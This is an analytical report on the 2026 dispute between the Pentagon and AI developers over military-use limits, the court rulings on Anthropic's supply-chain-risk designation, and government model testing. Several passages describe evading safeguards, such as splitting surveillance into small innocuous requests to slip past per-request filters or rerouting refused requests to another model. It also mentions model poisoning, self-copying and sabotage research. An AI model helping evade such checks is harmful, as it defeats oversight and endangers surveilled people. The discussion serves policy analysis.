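OpenAI argues that supplying its model only through the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need the model on the device itself. This is convincing for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still pick targets and send them to a connected drone, so the cloud alone does not prevent automated targeting. Who hosts a model can also determine whose rules apply. TechRadar reported that the Pentagon used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud while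 OpenAI still banned military use, because Microsoft's service was not under the same policies.

Engineers with security clearance may notice things that software misses. Under the contract amendment of 27 February, OpenAI's engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run US military operations. Their job is to help government staff install and use the system, which is different from auditing it. Secrecy rules would also limit what they could tell managers without clearance. The amendment has a section on "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it, so OpenAI may have extensive inspection rights or hardly any. The Intercept found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI, though it had not yet received their contracts for classified networks.

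A developer's limits also matter less when its customer has other models available. Hegseth's strategy requires AI systems built from parts the Pentagon can replace quickly. If one model refuses an officer's request, the officer might then send it to another.

### Government-specific models

A government-specific model is a version built for state customers, often with fewer refusals. Customers can have ordinary reasons to want one. For example, an analyst who has to summarise a captured bomb-making manual needs a model that will discuss bombs. But by reducing refusals, the developer gives up part of a safeguard that it alone controlled.

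Amodei wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to provide custom models for national security customers. The Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov, according to thezvi. OpenAI claims that other developers reduced their models' guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies, but Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced its two restrictions through both its contract and safeguards built into its models. Both accounts could be true if Claude Gov refuses fewer requests overall but still refuses the uses that the two restrictions prohibit.

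The Pentagon wanted something similar from OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security and with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case, obtained the document through a freedom of information lawsuit, having asked only for final contracts. Another released document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a contract version with the same number. OpenAI says that the text was an early draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract but later retracted this. The Pentagon says that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The government has redacted the section under the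 same heading in the 27 February version. The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

GenAI.mil also runs versions adapted for government, as Vincent reported. Under Pentagon guidance from October 2026, buyers may ask how a developer trains, filters and moderates a model, and a contractor has 15 business days to answer a complaint about an output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The guidance is aimed at political bias, but answers about filters could also reveal how a developer enforces its limits on military use. The guidance may not apply to classified networks, because the White House memo it is based on exempts national security systems, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* noted.

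### An example: profiles from purchased location data

Suppose a Pentagon office that protects bases buys a year of phone-location records from a data broker. The records contain device numbers but no names. The office asks a model to find every phone that was near a protest outside a base, work out where its owner lives from where the phone is at night, and match the address to a name. It also asks for a profile of each person's job, religion and regular contacts. Several thousand Americans are in the data, and the office has no warrant.

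Under "all lawful purposes", the office may go ahead if the law allows it. Amodei writes that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, while Parnell says that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. Both could be right if the law does not count analysing purchased records as surveillance, which government lawyers would be the first to judge. Other rules on military activity at home might stop the office, but the contract would add no further limits. The office could therefore probably go ahead once a lawyer had approved the request. The same is probably true for xAI and, unless "should not" turns out to be binding, for Google.

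Anthropic's exclusion would forbid the request. Amodei gave almost this example, warning that AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a full picture of a person's life "automatically and at massive scale". A request to trace one suspected foreign agent through the same records would be harder to judge, because it targets one person and Anthropic supports lawful counterintelligence. Amodei does not say in his statement how many people must be surveilled for it to count as "mass" surveillance.

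OpenAI's original wording did not settle whether the office could use the model to search purchased records about protests near bases. The office could have argued that such a narrow search was not "unconstrained", or that records on open sale were not "private". The amended wording forbids the search because the office would be deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. The clause is not limited to mass surveillance, so it also appears to protect a single suspect, if that person is American. On this point OpenAI's text is stricter than Anthropic's exclusion.

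OpenAI's wording still leaves gaps. If the office were studying foreigners' phones and picked up Americans by accident, it could say it had not tracked them intentionally. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, although OpenAI plainly presents the clause as banning more than that.

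Even a clear ban depends on detecting violations. An analyst could split surveillance work into small requests, such as grouping coordinates, finding the address nearest to each group and summarising a list of visits. None of these looks like surveillance on its own, and a delivery company might ask for the same things. A filter that examines one request at a time would probably miss the pattern. Someone with a clearance, access to the whole log and a reason to look might see it.

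### Should a supplier have a say?

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide military policy. Trump put this bluntly in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026): "WE will decide the fate of our Country". The argument also has an operational side, because commanders plan around the tools they have, and a supplier whose model may refuse during an operation can influence a decision it will not have to answer for. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Khlaaf, who thinks that a model with minimal refusals would have little or no protection, also told The Intercept that companies should not be making "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations", including what guardrails should constrain a state's military.

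Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose other contractors. Declining to sell something is different from giving the buyer orders, because the buyer can go to a competitor or build its own. In February, however, Claude was the only model on the classified networks, and defence officials admitted to Axios that replacing it would be very difficult, so a refusal from Anthropic came close to a veto. By September the Pentagon had moved most of the work to other suppliers. The democratic objection is strongest against a sole supplier and is much weaker once there are several.

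"All lawful purposes" also leaves the decision to the executive branch rather than directly to voters. The executive interprets the law, sometimes in secret, and applies policies that it can rewrite. In April, Congress was far from passing any rules on military AI, according to Axios. A president still answers to voters in a way that a company does not. But an official who cites democratic control to resist a supplier's limits may in practice be defending the discretion of the president's appointees.

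The supplier's case is different for each exclusion. With autonomous weapons, Anthropic was refusing to sell its model for a job it thought the model could not do safely. The developer may know more about its model's failures than the buyer does. The Pentagon can answer that it tests its own weapons, as Directive 3000.09 requires, and that an imperfect weapon may be better than none against an enemy who has one. Evidence could settle much of this disagreement, but Amodei's statement contains no test results. The joint research that the Pentagon did not take up might have produced some. If models became reliable enough, this objection would no longer apply.

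The surveillance exclusion would still apply to a more accurate model, because greater accuracy would make the surveillance more intrusive. For this exclusion, Anthropic relied on the freedom of any business to refuse work it considers wrong. Anyone who defends that freedom has to defend it for other companies too, including one that refused to help the United States protect an ally, which some of Anthropic's supporters might find harder to accept.

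Amodei's last argument was that the law has not kept up with AI. The government could already buy location records, but no agency had enough analysts to turn millions of them into profiles of named people. A model can do that work overnight, so rules that were tolerable before may no longer be. A supplier and its customer can write limits into a contract sooner than Congress can pass a law, but the contract binds only the two of them, and they can renegotiate it in private. Proposals to put the limits into statute would avoid those weaknesses.

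Amodei also mentioned that members of both parties in Congress oppose the purchase of such records without a warrant. This supports his view that the law is out of date, but also means legislators knew about the practice and had not banned it. Their inaction could be read as delay or as consent, and that reading partly determines whether Anthropic was filling a gap in the law or overriding a choice Congress had made.

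## Can a government punish a developer for setting limits?

The administration told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, told military contractors to stop dealing with the company at all, and designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. These measures went much further than ending the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic and buying from a competitor, which the Pentagon could have done. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. In August 2026 a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, so the Pentagon can still keep Anthropic's models out of defence work.

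### What the government barred

In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out, and wrote that the government would not do business with the company again. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have stopped an airline that carries soldiers from using Claude to answer passengers' emails. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces both posts in full.

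The formal designations followed on 3 March. One was made under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which goes back to 2010, when Congress feared that enemies would attack military computer systems through their suppliers. The section lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The other was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. The Pentagon then ended its own contracts with Anthropic, started taking Claude off its networks and told its other contractors not to hire the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

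| Measure | Who had to obey it | What it barred | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive, 27 February | All federal agencies | Any use of Anthropic's technology | The San Francisco court blocked it |
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Every company doing business with the US military | Any commercial dealings with Anthropic | The San Francisco court blocked it |
| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic's products in national security systems | The San Francisco court struck it down |
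| FASCSA designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic's products in Pentagon work | The Washington court upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Anthropic went to two courts because of the 2018 act. Hickey (2026) notes in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under the act can petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of receiving notice. Anthropic did so on 9 March. On the same day, it challenged the other measures in a federal trial court in San Francisco, where the company is based.

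### The San Francisco ruling

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction that suspended the measures challenged in her court while the case continued. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

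On 27 August Lin decided most of the case for Anthropic by summary judgment, which a court can grant without a trial when there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. One question was whether Anthropic met the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. Section 3252 requires a danger that an "adversary" could "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as covering hidden acts such as planting malicious code. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements.

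The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its chief technology officer. Michael argued that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" over the military and that this met the legal definition. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had stated its terms openly, in a negotiation, and had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. She reasoned that the statute would hardly limit the secretary if stubbornness over a contract made a company an adversary.

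The evidence did not support Michael's other warning, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Once Anthropic has delivered a Claude Gov model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon has tested and approved it. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce its two exclusions on those systems. This undercuts Fortune's February report that safeguards built into the model helped to enforce them, at least for the version the military was using.

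The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude. AI models are opaque, so a supplier might be able to hide something in one, and Lin's order does not rule this out. But the government accepted that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, so its only remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

Hegseth had also skipped steps required by law. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he mentioned none in his letters to six committees. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael assessed it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation in 2025, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

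### Was it retaliation?

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A company claiming retaliation must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

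The Pentagon argued that it would have taken the same action if Anthropic had said nothing publicly. It said the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the government acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. In the Pentagon's view, a company that refused the term without speaking publicly would have posed the same risk.

Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for about two years. During that time it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and nobody raised a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. Hegseth then threatened the designation, and the penalties came the day after Amodei published his statement.

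The timing is weaker evidence than Lin suggests. Hegseth tied his threat on 24 February to the contract, giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Amodei then refused and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same statement, so the dates cannot show whether the government was punishing the refusal or the criticism.

The officials' written statements are harder to explain away. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close". It is difficult to see why he would want a deal with a company he expected to sabotage the armed forces.

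The government has more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it governs. Lin held that it could not use that freedom here. A customer can stop buying from a supplier, but it cannot forbid other companies to trade with that supplier. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient test, because the bans covered agencies with no role in national security and business with no connection to the military.

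Lin also held that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to answer before it lost the right to compete for government work. But she rejected its claim that Trump's directive breached the separation of powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She left the exact remedy to a separate order but refused the government's request to delay a permanent injunction by seven days. Her ruling was still in effect on 25 September, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

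### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. On 8 April Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. They said the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported.

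At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). In early June, Anthropic told the court that it had received the Pentagon's decision on whether to reconsider the designation. The court then joined a second petition, No. 26-1162, to the original, No. 26-1049.

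On 25 September the judges ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined him. His argument relies on the wording of the 2018 act, which lists sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function and extracting data, and ends the list with "or otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that "manipulate" had to mean something malicious, like the words before it. Katsas disagreed, holding that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

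Katsas then had to identify something that Anthropic might do to Claude. Anthropic says it trains restrictions into the model to prevent tasks it does not want Claude to perform. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might restrict Claude further, so that it refused work the Pentagon considered both necessary and allowed by the contract. He called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, as quoted in Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

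By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Katsas thought it enough that the company trained Claude and could supply updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. He also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. Lin had dealt with one such case, in which the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone had caused it on purpose. Katsas thought this hardly mattered, because even an unintended refusal can disrupt an operation.

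Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a risk for which the government may blacklist it, according to Formosa Deportiva. The statute's wording allows both readings. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the other items do not require malice. But the list starts with sabotage, and people do not usually say that a seller has manipulated a product when the buyer already knew its limits.

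Henderson's argument works better for the restrictions Anthropic had disclosed than for ones it might add later. The Pentagon said it feared future versions, and it might not discover a new restriction until the model refused an order. The Pentagon tests each version before deciding whether to install it, but testing can miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. The fear therefore has some basis, though it applies to every model the Pentagon has not built itself.

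The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It accepted that Anthropic's speech was protected and that the designation had harmed the company, but it found "no causal connection" between the speech and the harm, holding that Hegseth had acted because the negotiations failed. It excused the lack of advance notice on grounds of urgency, since the war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

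That last holding is in some tension with the D.C. Circuit's decision of 18 August in a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had publicly labelled a Chinese military company. According to Lin's order, that court required the government to give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a reply before applying such a label, unless it could show a particular need for urgency. The war may have created that need in Anthropic's case. But the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which makes it harder to believe that it could not have waited a week for a reply.

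### How both rulings can stand

The two courts were interpreting different statutes. Section 3252 refers to an adversary who may "subvert" a system, and the 2018 act refers to any person who may "manipulate" a product, so a company can fall outside one definition and inside the other. Katsas and Rao said they had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco decision.

The findings about speech are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's criticism was a substantial reason for the section 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit found that the same criticism had no causal connection with a designation that Hegseth made on the same day. Lin was also judging the angry posts and the wider bans, which look more like punishment, but she found retaliation in the designation papers as well. The law firm's analysis calls the two findings inconsistent, and that seems right.

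For now, a defence contractor has to separate its Pentagon work from everything else. Suppose a company designs radar parts for the Pentagon and scanners for hospitals. It can use Claude on the scanners, because Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings has no effect. The government conceded before Lin that no statute had authorised that ban. The FASCSA designation keeps Claude out of the radar work. If the company's contract includes two standard clauses, FAR 52.204-29 and 52.204-30, it may have to find out where that work uses Anthropic's products, report them and stop using them when the Pentagon directs. This includes indirect use, such as a subcontractor's software that contains Claude.

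It is less clear whether the designation bars a contractor from using Claude for the radar engineers' payroll. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the answer for general office functions to vary from case to case. A cautious company might avoid Claude entirely rather than check each use, and Anthropic would then lose business because of the designation that the law still allows. Civilian agencies can still buy from Anthropic.

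### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision. It repeated every argument the panel had rejected, from the meaning of "manipulate" to free speech. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) discussed the petition in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

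Petitions for rehearing by the full court usually fail. The law firm gives this one a better chance because the issues are new and important, one judge dissented and a court in California reached a conflicting result. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full D.C. Circuit reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. These cases show that the full court is willing to overrule such panels, but not how often it declines to.

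Anthropic has had far more outside support than the Pentagon. About 15 groups filed briefs for the company before the May hearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They included 149 former judges filing with a democracy group, former heads of the armed services, employees of OpenAI and Google, civil liberties organisations and the technology industry's trade associations. One brief supported the Pentagon. The number of briefs is weak evidence of who is right on the law, but the trade associations' involvement suggests other suppliers were worried about the precedent. In the San Francisco case, industry groups had told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process.

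### Could it happen to other suppliers?

The majority's reasoning could apply to any company that can alter its product and builds limits into it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a cloud provider would become a supply chain risk by saying it will cut off service if the government does not pay, or a logistics firm by refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection. The cloud example fits the ruling better, because the provider would be changing how its product works. The logistics firm would be withholding labour, which is harder to call manipulation of a product.

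OpenAI is a more immediate example because, by its own account, it can change its filters while the Pentagon is using the model. That gives it more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If the ability to build in restrictions is enough, OpenAI could qualify too. The main difference is that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", so there is no dispute about what the contract allows unless its filters block something the Pentagon wants. Google is probably less exposed, since it reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

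The Pentagon answers that the ruling covers a particular danger and does not punish disagreement. A commander has to know that a tool will work. Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two exclusions. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer under attack would see it differently. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to this uncertainty. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a tool on which missions depend.

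The ruling also has limits. The case involved a restricted model, an unresolved contract dispute and a war. Katsas relied on all three, and another court could rule differently in a case without them. The designation applies only to the Pentagon's procurement. A company can challenge it in court, and Katsas looked for evidence to support Hegseth's fear, though he did not require much.

These points support the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude, a right Anthropic never disputed. A designation also prevents contractors from choosing Claude for their own Pentagon work. The government told Lin that it needed this power because Anthropic could otherwise return as a subcontractor. That concern is sensible if the software goes into a weapon, but less persuasive if a contractor wants Claude to help write a progress report. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already allow some control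 over subcontractors, and that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo.

The majority's reasoning might also make suppliers less open about their safeguards. Katsas used Anthropic's account of Claude's restrictions as evidence against the company, so a competitor could publish less about what its model refuses to do. Doing this to avoid a designation would be risky, because a restriction hidden from the Pentagon would look much more like the sabotage that both statutes name.

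## Why did government safety testing move towards security agencies?

The Pentagon tests the models it buys to see whether they will do its work. Britain, by contrast, opened a testing institute in November 2023 to find out whether the newest models could harm the public. The institute has since put "security" in its name and begun working with a defence laboratory. In the United States, the director of the NSA now decides which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. Washington has therefore gone further than Britain, which added security partners to a civilian institute but did not hand a security agency one of the main decisions.

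### Britain's change of name

Security was part of the British institute's work from the beginning. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four things to test: how much a model could help attackers, its effects on society, the strength of its safeguards, and loss of control, in which people can no longer restrain the model. It argued that only governments could run tests bearing on national security, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge.

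By February 2024 the institute (AISI) had begun work on all four. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that models' scores on a set of 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent in two years. Its staff also asked a model to suggest careers for fictional teenagers. The model recommended diplomacy 93 per cent of the time for a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomacy 13 per cent of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian.

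Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would gain a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry. It would also assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The original plan had included bias, under effects on society, but freedom of speech had not been among the four priorities.

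Kyle argued in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that AISI's scientists were not politicians and should not decide what counts as discrimination. That is a reasonable worry about official verdicts, but the careers study hardly needed a verdict, because it measured a gap between two groups that readers could judge for themselves. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He named one that supports work on reducing discrimination, but did not say whether anyone in it could test models before release.

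Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The institute's list of publications mostly supports both statements. Since the renaming, it has published research on whether models can copy themselves without human help, how well they persuade people, whether they mislead voters, why they flatter users and whether they would sabotage safety research. It has also announced funding for 60 projects on alignment. However, no title since February 2025 mentions bias. The titles don't show how staff divide their time, so the balance may have shifted, but the range of tests is much wider than the new name suggests.

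Loss of human control over AI stayed in AISI's remit, although the press release named only harms committed by people. In Munich, Kyle said that AISI's scientists also wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and he called losing that control potentially catastrophic.

Dstl's task is to help assess "dual-use scientific capabilities", such as knowledge of chemistry that could serve a drug company or a weapons programme. In Munich, Kyle described this work as planned, but in his letter he said it was already under way. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took the partnership as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. The group thought this would endanger national security because the models are themselves vulnerable to cyberattack. Kyle's documents describe an assessment of risks and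 mention no military product. But a defence laboratory could also use what it learns about a model's value to an enemy to help the British armed forces, and ministers did not describe any barrier between the two uses.

The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI, including Claude, could improve public services, so defence was not the only possible customer. The government was testing a company's models while discussing whether to use them, a conflict of interest that would have existed even if the armed forces had not been involved.

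### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute was working closely with security agencies well before it changed its name. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) on 20 November 2024, under President Joe Biden. The institute chaired the taskforce, whose members included the Pentagon, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories.

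The task force's subjects ranged from nuclear and biological security to "conventional military capabilities". Its members included the CDAO, the Pentagon office that awarded contracts to four AI developers eight months later, so the government's safety body was already planning tests with a future buyer of the models.

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed "under the guise of national security", but he kept national security as the centre's main reason for testing. The centre would lead unclassified evaluations and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also look for backdoors in adversaries' models, compare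 American and foreign systems, and develop tests with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

Opinions differed on how much this changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition with other countries.

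MacKenzie is more convincing about the tests themselves, since the task force survived and had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, and the centre kept the agreements with developers that it had inherited. Carvao makes the better case about the purpose of testing. In July 2026, for example, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. That result is useful both to people defending networks and to officials who want to know whether the United States is ahead.

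The word "demonstrable" may matter more than the new name. Testers can already demonstrate that a model explains how to make a toxin, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a future model will resist correction, a risk Lutnick's list did not include.

### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI inherited testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dating from August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, it renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five.

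Under the agreements, CAISI's staff can test an unreleased model, often one with reduced safeguards, alongside specialists from other agencies. A chemist from a national laboratory might check whether the model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, while someone from the NSA might test how far it can break into a practice network. The specialists report their conclusions through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the developer can use the findings to improve the model but is not obliged to. CAISI may test the model again after release.

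Lutnick had asked CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations, but the new agreements also support testing in classified environments. His request and the agreements are compatible if another agency leads the classified testing. CAISI would then arrange access to the model, and people outside CAISI would judge the most sensitive results.

There is good reason to keep a model without safeguards in a secure facility, because anyone who stole it would have a powerful tool that refuses almost nothing. Such a model also resembles the one the Pentagon wanted from OpenAI, which would rarely refuse requests. NIST did not state in its announcement what visiting evaluators may do with such a version besides test it, or when they must give it up. The agreements may contain strict rules on both points.

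The public learns little from this testing. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about tests. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but in its May announcement it did not list them or say how many dangerous abilities the testers had found or how many problems the developers had fixed.

### A director who lasted four days

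CAISI lost its new director two weeks before it announced the agreements. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started on a Monday in April 2026, and the White House forced him out that Thursday. The Washington Post reported this from unnamed sources, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were reportedly concerned that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration in court. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which also relies on the Post, says the White House removed Burns because it discovered he had worked there.

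If the Post's sources were right, the dispute with Anthropic is a more likely explanation for the objection to Burns than concern about a conflict of interest. A government can reasonably worry that a chief tester might favour a former employer, or that its competitors might suspect him of doing so. But that concern would also apply to OpenAI, where Burns had worked too, and the reported objection concerned only Anthropic. The centre could also have kept him out of evaluations of his former employers' models.

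His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department confirmed his departure but gave no reason, and that the director of NIST took over as acting head. The centre had three leaders in about three months, while models with advanced hacking abilities were arriving and the government was writing new rules for testing them.

The removal may also make recruitment harder. Many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. If officials exclude people who worked for a company that is out of favour, the centre has fewer experts to choose from, and the remaining experts may hesitate to take a job that depends on their former employer's relations with the White House.

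### The text of Executive Order 14409

The executive order of 2 June 2026, signed four weeks after the agreements, created a separate route for testing models with advanced cyber capabilities. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gives the work to the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, and the section does not mention CAISI.

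The three departments had to develop the classified benchmark and set the threshold for covered frontier models. The director of the NSA is responsible for "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. The director must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. That list leaves out the Commerce Department, whose testers had more experience evaluating unreleased models than almost anyone else in the government.

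The secrecy is not absolute. The order tells officials to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the officials decide what is appropriate. A company could therefore learn why its model crossed the threshold, and an outside researcher might too.

Section 3 also calls for the voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. That release may come much earlier than the public one. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to everyone else in April, the government could have it from 30 January. Because 30 days is a maximum, an offer of five days would also fit the order's wording.

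The government must protect what it receives. The order mentions confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property, disclosure and requirements on "use". It leaves the details to the framework, and the strictness of the rule on use could determine whether an agency testing a model may also employ it in a real operation during those 30 days.

The disclaimer at the end of the section rules out mandatory preclearance and permits as well as licensing. If the NSA found that a model could shut down a power grid and the developer still wanted to release it, section 3 would not let anyone stop the release. The disclaimer covers only that section, so it does not remove the government's powers under other laws. The administration had already used other means to require Anthropic to suspend access to a model.

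The White House finalised the framework by early August, around its deadline, but CBS News reported in September that the government had still not published it. So outsiders could not check how long the tests last, what agencies may do with a model while they have it, or what a developer gets in return for taking part.

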